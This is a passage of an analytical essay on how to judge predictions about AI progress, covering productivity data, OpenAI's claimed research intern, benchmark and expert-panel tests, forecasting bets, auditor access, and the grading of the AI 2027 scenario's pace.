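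Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which reprints an article from The Economist. A new data centre adds to output before its computers have done any work. Labour productivity, or output per hour, is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. These are the BLS figures for US businesses outside farming:

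| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but only to its long-term average, and it was higher in 2024 than it has been since. These figures will change, because BLS published them before the GDP revision and is due to update them on 8 December. Businesses outside farming produce about 76% of GDP, so if the whole revision applies to them, productivity growth over the year could rise to about 2.4%, which would not change this assessment much.

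The argument over 2025 shows how easily people read too much into early figures. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was moving from an "investment phase" into a "harvest phase", though he also said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. The Economist estimated growth of about 1.9% for the same year, just below the long-run average, and described a boom that had stalled. The official figure is now 2.3%, halfway between the two estimates.

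CSIS is sceptical for a different reason. It argues that the recent rise in productivity resembles the one in 2009, when employers cut hours faster than output fell, and not the one in the 1990s, when output grew rapidly. The latest data partly fit that description, since output grew by 2.3% over the past year and hours by only 0.2%. Employers might need fewer hours because of AI, or they might be hiring less for other reasons, and these totals don't show which.

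So the figures rule out explosive growth by 2026, and they make a large productivity boom across the US economy unlikely so far. They are consistent with AI already adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year. They are also consistent with METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, because the company's researchers are a tiny part of the economy. Even in the first year of the tripling example, with 2.4% of extra growth, the economy could look fairly ordinary if a war and an oil shock were holding back everything else.

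### Is growth the right test?

Some people would say that AI isn't transformative until growth rises, and their case is reasonable. Growth measures change across the whole economy, so a few impressive demonstrations can't move it much. And if AI could do any job more cheaply than a person, it is hard to see how output could fail to soar. Cotra has defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

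But Britain between 1800 and 1830 would have failed any such growth test by a wide margin, even though it was in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, the test's own standard for transformation. The Industrial Revolution counts as transformative because of the two centuries of growth that followed, so nobody can apply the test on that basis until long after the event. AI could also change who holds power, or kill a great many people, without a period of rapid growth first. A sustained rise in growth to 30% a year would be excellent evidence that AI had transformed the economy, but ordinary growth is much weaker evidence that AI has changed nothing important.

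The opposite complaint is that GDP growth will accelerate too late to be a useful signal. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to influence how AI turns out, will probably come before growth accelerates. The complaint is right when a government is deciding when to act, because waiting for the GDP figures may leave it too late to have much influence. Measurements of AI research are a better guide for that decision.

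Someone settling a bet can wait longer for the data. Two people betting on a forecast about 2036 could agree to use growth in 2045 to check what companies had claimed earlier. Suppose a company announces in 2030 that AI has automated all of science, and in 2045 the world economy is still growing at 3% a year. Either the company was wrong, or bottlenecks outside research held the economy back far more than most forecasters of explosive growth expected.

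## Who decides whether a prediction came true?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month, a much smaller goal than automating all of science. OpenAI had both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded, and it had changed its description of the intern in the meantime.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal on a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Neither phrase makes clear what the system would have to do. Altman seems to have known this, at least for the later goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes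 him saying that OpenAI aimed to have the researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave more detail to MIT Technology Review in March 2026. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned "an autonomous AI research intern" that could take on a small number of specific problems "by itself". The phrase "by itself" is Heaven's, and in the quoted remarks Pachocki describes an "automated" intern to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days.

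Pachocki did talk about autonomy in April, in the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). When the host asked how he would recognise an intern, he said it would differ from a full researcher in how long it could work "mostly autonomously" or in how specific its task had to be. He thought OpenAI had most of the pieces for a system that could try out a particular idea for improving a model, but he did not expect to be able to tell a system simply to "go solve alignment" that year.

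In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

| Date | What the intern would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Assist with research at the level of an intern | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Work on a few specific problems "by itself", including tasks of a few days | Delegate the tasks |
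| April 2026 | Work "mostly autonomously" on specific technical ideas | Supply the ideas |
| September 2026 | Carry out "well-defined" tasks, including some of a few days | Direct the work |

The length of the tasks stayed the same, and "well-defined" is close to "specific". But the September definition drops "autonomous" and adds "under human direction". This change may be small, because an employee who gets an assignment on Monday and hands in the results on Thursday is working under direction, and an autonomous system could do the same. The change would be larger if someone had to correct the system every few hours, because it would then be more like the coding tools that OpenAI's researchers already had.

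On that looser reading, OpenAI may have met its goal months early. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki said in March that AI could do in a weekend the experiments that used to take him a week of coding. He still would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". A week of coding on an experiment that someone else designed sounds very much like a well-defined task under human direction.

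OpenAI's evidence also suggests that people did more than assign tasks. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI said agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. They presumably needed even more help with tasks of a few days. The definition also includes no minimum success rate for the intern, so a system that finished one three-day task in twenty might qualify.

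OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI was counting the hours its agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still adds a full workday. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power than before.

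Something as ordinary as attendance at office hours may be better evidence. Some OpenAI teams hold these sessions to help researchers whose experiments have gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents had taken over work colleagues used to do, though only in technical support.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. The objection is strong, particularly because OpenAI published the final wording on the day it declared success. In its favour, OpenAI also published the intervention figure and warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measurements of agents suggested, both of which it could have left out if it only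 wanted a good headline.

Gear Live would rather watch whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. But that would test the speed of AI progress, and OpenAI could have an AI intern even if progress didn't speed up.

After the announcement, FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI had met a stricter milestone, which required an "autonomous" system. Its doubts were mainly about what "autonomous" meant. More data on the agents would help, but the question fails the clairvoyance test because two people could agree on every intervention in OpenAI's records and still disagree about how many an autonomous system is allowed.

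### Written tests

Forecasters can avoid arguments over a word like "autonomous" by naming tests in advance, as Metaculus has done for two questions about general AI. Its *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets the easier standard, often called weak AGI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a March 2026 copy of the harder question, for which forecasters then estimated a date of September 2032. Both questions require an AI system to pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a computer and to people and try to tell which is which.

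| Ability | Weak AGI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the computer |
| Knowledge | 90% on questions that need common sense | 90% on questions from many fields |
| Technical skill | A score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam, the SAT | 90% on coding problems like those in job interviews |
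| Practical skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours' play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |

Tests like these stop either side from changing the standard once the result is known, but the standard also can't adapt when the world changes. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so a judge now has to imagine what would have won its silver prize. The weak AGI question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a reasonable precaution against memorised answers, but today's models are trained on so much of the internet that few developers could show they had kept to the limit, even if their model did well on the exam.

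A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* points out that specialised programs have often managed tasks that people thought would require general intelligence. Even ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, sometimes convinced people that it was human. Metaculus guards against this by requiring one unified system, which rules out four specialised programs bundled together. But traders in a tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that even the harder Metaculus question would prove too easy at 76%. That figure is little more than a guess by a few people about how the market's creator will judge, because the answer depends on whether he or she feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

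The harder question could also be too hard for some purposes, because a system that had automated all of AI research would still fail its criteria if it couldn't assemble a model car.

Under Metaculus's rules for the weak AGI question, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers can be enough to establish that it has passed. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. For the harder question, Metaculus staff decide whether the Turing test was well designed.

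Another question relies entirely on the developer's own reports. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), forecasters predict when OpenAI will report that a system has reached the "High" and "Critical" levels of self-improvement in its safety policy. Their estimates were December 2028 for "High" and September 2031 for "Critical". Like FutureSearch's question about Google, this one is easy to settle but leaves out anything the company doesn't report.

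Even an exact score can be disputed, because it depends on how the tester sets up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see and remember. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which favours no company's models, and the higher one with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory.

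Suppose two people had bet on whether any AI would score at least 90% by the end of 2026. Each could now cite an official score and claim the money. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to use for that. But someone who wants to know what OpenAI's technology can do should probably allow OpenAI's own software, since OpenAI's researchers can use it too. Either rule would have settled the bet if they had agreed on it beforehand.

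Even the higher score wouldn't establish general intelligence. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, argues that matching people on such tests is necessary for AGI. AGI may require more than that.

### Expert panels

A panel can judge systems that nobody had imagined when the question was written. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. No company can settle that question by itself, and an obsolete test can't delay the answer.

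A panel's verdict depends on who is on it. Suppose five experts have different standards for AGI, which AI will meet in 2027, 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2045. In 2031, a majority will agree that AGI exists. If a sceptic whose standard AI will meet in 2040 replaces the expert with the lowest standard, a majority won't agree until 2036, five years later, even though the AI is the same. Experts may also raise their standards as they get used to what AI can do.

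Some people wouldn't trust experts to decide. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* made the outcome depend on whether "industry experts" agreed. One trader was interested in betting but refused those terms, saying such experts are biased.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a large financial stake in whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because under their partnership Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to use in a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once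 its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The reported wording was about the *ability* to generate profits, which is harder to check than actual profits, so the companies might have argued over whether a system that hadn't yet earned anything qualified. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a popular product that was nowhere near AGI, and a far more capable system might make no profit if competitors had similar ones.

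TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the early clause as vague and says that OpenAI alone could invoke it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft from that. The panel offered less protection against a late declaration, because it would verify OpenAI's claim but not look for AGI itself.

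In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the same clause. It is less clear whether the panel still has a say over Microsoft's access to research methods. But a verdict would no longer affect the payments, because they now end on a date nobody can dispute. This makes planning easier for both companies but removes one of the best reasons to pay for a careful verdict on AGI.

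### Bets

Two people who bet against each other have good reason to look for loopholes before they agree on the terms. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their detailed protocol, three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as at least as human as two of the three people. Manifold's *AGI When?* still refers traders to the bet as one model for a good Turing test.

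The protocol protects Kapor from losing to a program like ELIZA, which might fool someone for five minutes but not for two hours. But conversation is still a poor test of research ability. An excellent automated scientist might fail because its developer had trained it to admit that it was an AI, and a system that converses very well might be useless in a laboratory. Kapor could also win because nobody organised the test in time, even if a system that would have passed already existed.

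Informal bets often depend on one person to judge the outcome, and that person may not be there at the end. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and the traders then had to discuss how to settle the market. Naming a substitute judge at the start would have avoided the problem.

Ren's published set of dated AI predictions includes another useful precaution. One prediction is about whether AI can watch a video of a chess game and reliably tell when a player has broken the rule that you must move a piece you touch. The answer counts as "yes" only if outsiders have first had ample opportunity to search for games that the system gets wrong. A company can nearly always find a few impressive successes to show, but withstanding a determined search for failures is much harder, so the same rule would make a claim about automated research more convincing.

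### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have settled some of the arguments about the research intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 20 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, even if the classifier was right about the other 60. An auditor could examine a random sample of the uncertain cases and check what the interventions were, since granting permission to use a computer is very different from pointing out that an experiment is testing the wrong thing.

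On the day of OpenAI's announcement, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for mandatory safety standards for further AI development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki's concern was safety, but auditors with the access needed to enforce such standards could also check a company's claims about what its AI can do.

Auditors can do little about a vague definition. They might establish exactly how often people stepped in to help OpenAI's agents, but they still couldn't tell whether that was too often. They also need the company's permission for access and publication, as METR did for its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. A legal right of access would help, as would a contract that lets the auditor publish its verdict without the company's approval.

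### Rules for March 2028

OpenAI still has time to agree on a test for its next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but descriptions of the goal already differ. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the October 2025 version as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In September 2026, OpenAI wrote of a researcher that would work "under human supervision", so autonomy has become less prominent here too. Kahn interprets the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and would need less human input.

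It is unclear what the system would study, because "AI researcher" could mean an AI that does research or a researcher who studies AI. Heaven describes a system for problems in mathematics, biology, business and policy, while OpenAI mentioned only deep learning and alignment in its September description.

The following rules keep the October 2025 promise of autonomy but limit the research to AI:

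1. The question is whether, by 31 March 2028, OpenAI has an AI system that can carry out substantial AI research projects at least as well as skilled people do.
2. Outside auditors draw 20 projects at random from a list of unpublished projects that independent research groups have completed or abandoned. Each must have taken at least a month of skilled work, and at least half must have results that a computer can't score.
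3. The system gets the goal that the research group started with, but not the group's method or results. It has to plan the work and choose the experiments itself.
4. After that, people may stop the system for safety reasons, but they may not advise it, correct it or choose between its results. If they stop a project, the system fails that project.
5. OpenAI chooses the model and the harness before it sees any of the projects, and can't change them during the test. The system may not spend more on a project than the research group did, counting wages and computing power.
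6. An editor puts the system's report and the group's report into the same format. Three outside experts compare them without knowing which is which. The system succeeds if at least two of the experts think its work is at least as good.
7. The system passes if it succeeds on at least 10 of the 20 projects.
8. The auditors see complete records of the test and can publish the verdict without OpenAI's permission.
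9. Three people settle any disputes about whether everyone followed the rules. OpenAI names one, people who expect the system to fail name another, and those two choose the third. Each has a named substitute.
10. The test can run until 30 September 2028, but only on a system that existed by 31 March. A pause in development doesn't extend the deadline. If OpenAI refuses the test, it can't claim success, and anyone who has bet on the outcome gets their money back.

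The auditors include abandoned projects because people fail too. Choosing only successful projects would hold the system to a higher standard than the researchers. A month is an arbitrary minimum, but it is clearly longer than the intern's few days.

Twenty projects are enough to tell a poor system from a good one. If the projects are independent and the system has a 30% chance of matching the people on each, it will pass about 5% of the time. With a 70% chance, it will pass about 98% of the time. The result is much less reliable near the threshold, where a system with a 50% chance on each project passes 59% of the time.

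The projects would also differ from OpenAI's own research, because few independent groups can afford experiments with a frontier model. A system could therefore pass and still struggle with work OpenAI needs done. The auditors could add some of OpenAI's unpublished projects to the list, but they would have to make sure the system had never seen the company's notes on them.

OpenAI might reply that it only promised a researcher that works under supervision. That is also easy to test. The auditors could let people advise and correct the system for up to 5% of the time the original work took, or eight hours on a 160-hour project. OpenAI could run both tests and publish both results. If its system passed only the supervised test, OpenAI could say so without anyone having to argue about what "autonomous" had meant.

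## How is a dated scenario graded before it has run its course?

OpenAI's March 2028 date is more than a year away, and a forecast that consists only of a date can't be checked in the meantime. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without predicting what would happen before then. So Redwood had to work out what the intervening years would look like if the prediction were likely to come true.

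AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It gives figures along the way for test scores, company revenues and much else. Such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story. The project therefore grades the scenario by how fast events are moving along the path it describes, instead of judging the whole story true or false.

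### The pace calculation

For each measure, the grader finds out when the world reached a certain level and when the scenario reaches the same level, counting from the start of the scenario:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it really took

If the scenario has AI reaching some level after 8 months and it took 12, the pace is 8/12, or 67%. A pace of 100% is on schedule.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. Its pace was therefore between about 30% and 50% of the scenario's, depending on which days in June and October you use. The project's own figure was 44%.

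AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, combined results like these into an overall pace of about 65%. The individual measures varied a great deal:

| Measure | Scenario | By the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% at the time of grading for mid-2025 | Far behind |
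| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | Between the two, or just above | 66% or 104% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 44% |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate | About that early-2025 estimate | 17% |
| Computing power | Steep growth | Mostly as predicted | Mostly on pace |

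There are two figures for time horizons because the graph that the authors shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model they had meant to show. The corrected curve is better evidence about their reasoning, but a judge should grade the published one, because readers could not have known that the authors meant something else.

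The pace can also be used to calculate new dates. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating coding in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027. Using the same method, the authors calculated that the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

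Measuring pace makes small early delays look more serious. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was only about a month behind. But making five months' progress in six months is a pace of 83%, which would put AI four months behind the scenario by the time it automated coding.

### Which average?

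The 65% depends on how the authors averaged. Their other ways of combining the categories gave figures as low as 58%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought mattered less than how capable AI became with it.

If the seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, are at half pace, the same AI progress averages 73% over the predictions but 60% over the five categories. With the project's real results, automated coding would arrive in about April 2028 at 58% of the predicted pace and in May 2027 at 84%.

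The authors have a good reason for preferring categories, but they gave it after seeing the results. Anyone who publishes a scenario could avoid this problem by publishing the weights with it.

### The uplift estimate

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the average for a different reason. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development. The project had given itself only 17% on that measure. The newsletter also argued that most of the measures behind the 65% had little to do with what AI could do in the real world.

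Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, and Lifland replied that the grade was low mainly because they had changed their view of the past. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already helping researchers a fair amount. METR then published its trial in which programmers took longer with AI, and the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. They now think that at the end of 2025 AI was helping only about as much as they had first assumed it was at the start.

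As an invented example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising steadily from 1.3x to 1.6x over nine months. The authors later decide that it actually rose from 1.05x to 1.35x in that time. The increase was 0.3, as they predicted, but the scenario reaches 1.35x after 1.5 months rather than nine, so the pace is graded as 1.5/9, or 17%.

Kokotajlo described the real case in much the same way, saying that the slope was about right but the whole line was too high. In a reply to readers of the grading, the AI Futures Project said the grade was "arguably" too harsh. Lifland also wrote that the pace was 17% *slower* than predicted, which would normally mean 83% of the predicted pace, but both men's explanation fits 17% of the predicted pace much better.

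They have a point, since an error about the state of AI in April 2025 differs from an error about how fast it would change. But a lower starting point can still delay the result. In a simple model that Kokotajlo used later, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 0.05 to 0.3 would take about 13 months. A fair judge could report separate grades for the level and the slope, but should use the published starting point for the official grade. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their grades by revising the starting point once they knew the outcome.

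### Claims without numbers

The authors also commented on most of the scenario's sentences that contain no figures, and found that most were on pace. For example, the scenario describes AI agents in 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, though many companies still find uses for them. They called this broadly accurate. They were less happy with their prediction that one company would be three to nine months ahead of its American and Chinese competitors, because the lead among the top US companies seemed to be two months at most. They admitted that their account of how companies train models to follow written principles was an easy prediction, since it was already true when they published it.

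Several readers thought these grades were too lenient. One asked how anyone could grade the size of the lead without saying which company was leading. Another noted that, according to the project's own chart, Agent-1, the scenario's AI model for late 2025, should be able to do tasks of a week or more with 80% reliability. No such model existed, yet the project had marked much of the scenario's description of Agent-1 as correct. A third reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than saying the danger existed.

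A story can also make claims clear enough to be judged wrong. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government brings its AI projects together and gives priority to acquiring computing power. In August the authors called that chapter "more of a miss" because, as far as they could tell, this had not happened.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

By August 2026 the grade had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Revenue had kept growing quickly. A few months after the grade of 44%, Lifland had told Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend. A company's official valuation changes only when it raises money, so a single funding round can turn a bad grade into a good one.

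But the AI Futures Project had also changed what it was grading. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had gone well. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for those inside companies. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% could therefore come from these changes. The biggest error in August was in predicting a survey measure of how much the public worried about AI, and the authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. That may be true, but they would have been less likely to question the measure if the survey results had matched their prediction.

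AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the project preferred to forecast that milestone from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift at AI companies was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

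The date is very sensitive to the first of those guesses:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo took as roughly a lower bound | April 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

In November 2026, new evidence about uplift changed the verdict. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and concluded that this was five months ahead of the scenario. A level due 24 months after publication had arrived after 19, which is 126% of the scenario's pace.

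One result like that need not bring the average up to schedule. If four measures are at 75% and a fifth is at 126%, the average is 85%. Lifland and colleagues gave the fifth measure, uplift, far more weight because the rest of the scenario depends on it. AI that speeds up research makes the next AI model arrive sooner, while a higher valuation doesn't, except perhaps by making it easier to raise money. This is a good reason to look at uplift first, but it was just as good a reason in February, when the same approach would have given a figure well below 65%.

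The scenario's uplift of 1.9x for the end of 2026 and METR's 1.7x for November measure different things. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines its multiplier as the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which means better methods, while METR's figure covers all progress, including what comes from more computing power. On the assumptions Cotra used to check METR's result, an overall speed-up of 1.7x means that better methods arrive 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, which is ahead of the scenario. If AI caused only half of the speed-up METR measured, the overall figure is 1.4x and better methods arrive 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly behind the scenario. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is the part of METR's assessment that outsiders can least check.

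Kokotajlo and Lifland both now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their methods gave different dates, however. The project's main model gave a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that matched the 1.7x. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.

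### Objections to the new verdict

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic is progressing faster but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. The other likely cause is extra computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for a company not to give more of it to researchers who were getting much more done. On one model, doubling this computing power relative to the trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no change in the uplift from AI.

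Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts hard to believe. In the model he uses, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 50 times as many researchers. That would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its research staff than its AI. The trades that OpenAI's researchers said they would make imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But Tadepalli says OpenAI asked them about going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than giving up AI entirely, so their answers leave out whatever the older model contributed. OpenAI may also differ from Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

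Naam objects to the scenario's curve for time horizons. On the original curve, AI would be completing tasks that take people months by November 2026. Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, AI was completing real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, so the scenario's figure was too high by a factor of more than 100. That gap is about seven doublings, which would take more than two years if horizons double every four months.

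The scenario predicted the length of tasks on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that it assumed a gap between that scale and real work, so this prediction should be graded on test tasks. But Naam's figures are evidence against the scenario's next step, in which AI that does well on such tasks takes over the research.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asks why METR's report changed so many minds when the companies had been saying much the same for months. One answer is that the companies were grading themselves. Still, a grade that goes from well behind to well ahead because of one report is not very stable. Cotra, who found the report convincing, has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother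 Jones.

### Two other checks

Near the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest began asking people to predict several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the answers of 421 forecasters with what happened, in a review written together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
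| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

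The forecasters did well on most of the tests. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting about half the actual amount, and about public concern, expecting three times the actual level. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as the starting point. Epoch thinks most forecasters would have guessed too low even with the right figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

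AI Digest found most of the forecasters through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. They predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 went wrong in the other direction. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which meant that more than half of the roughly two and a quarter doublings needed to get from five hours to 24 had happened within weeks. Cotra wrote on her blog,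 Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra had other evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She also doubted that a horizon of 100 hours would mean much. A month's work can often be split into pieces that take a few days. If AI systems can plan and divide the work well enough, a model that manages 80-hour tasks might continue to make progress on projects of almost any size. The horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the model's abilities.

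### Does this tell us anything about the transition?

In the same January predictions, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters told her this was too high, but after the news in February, she thought it was about right again. She quadrupled her time-horizon forecast but left the 10% unchanged, because she thought full automation would also require research judgment and creativity, where AI still seemed weaker than people.

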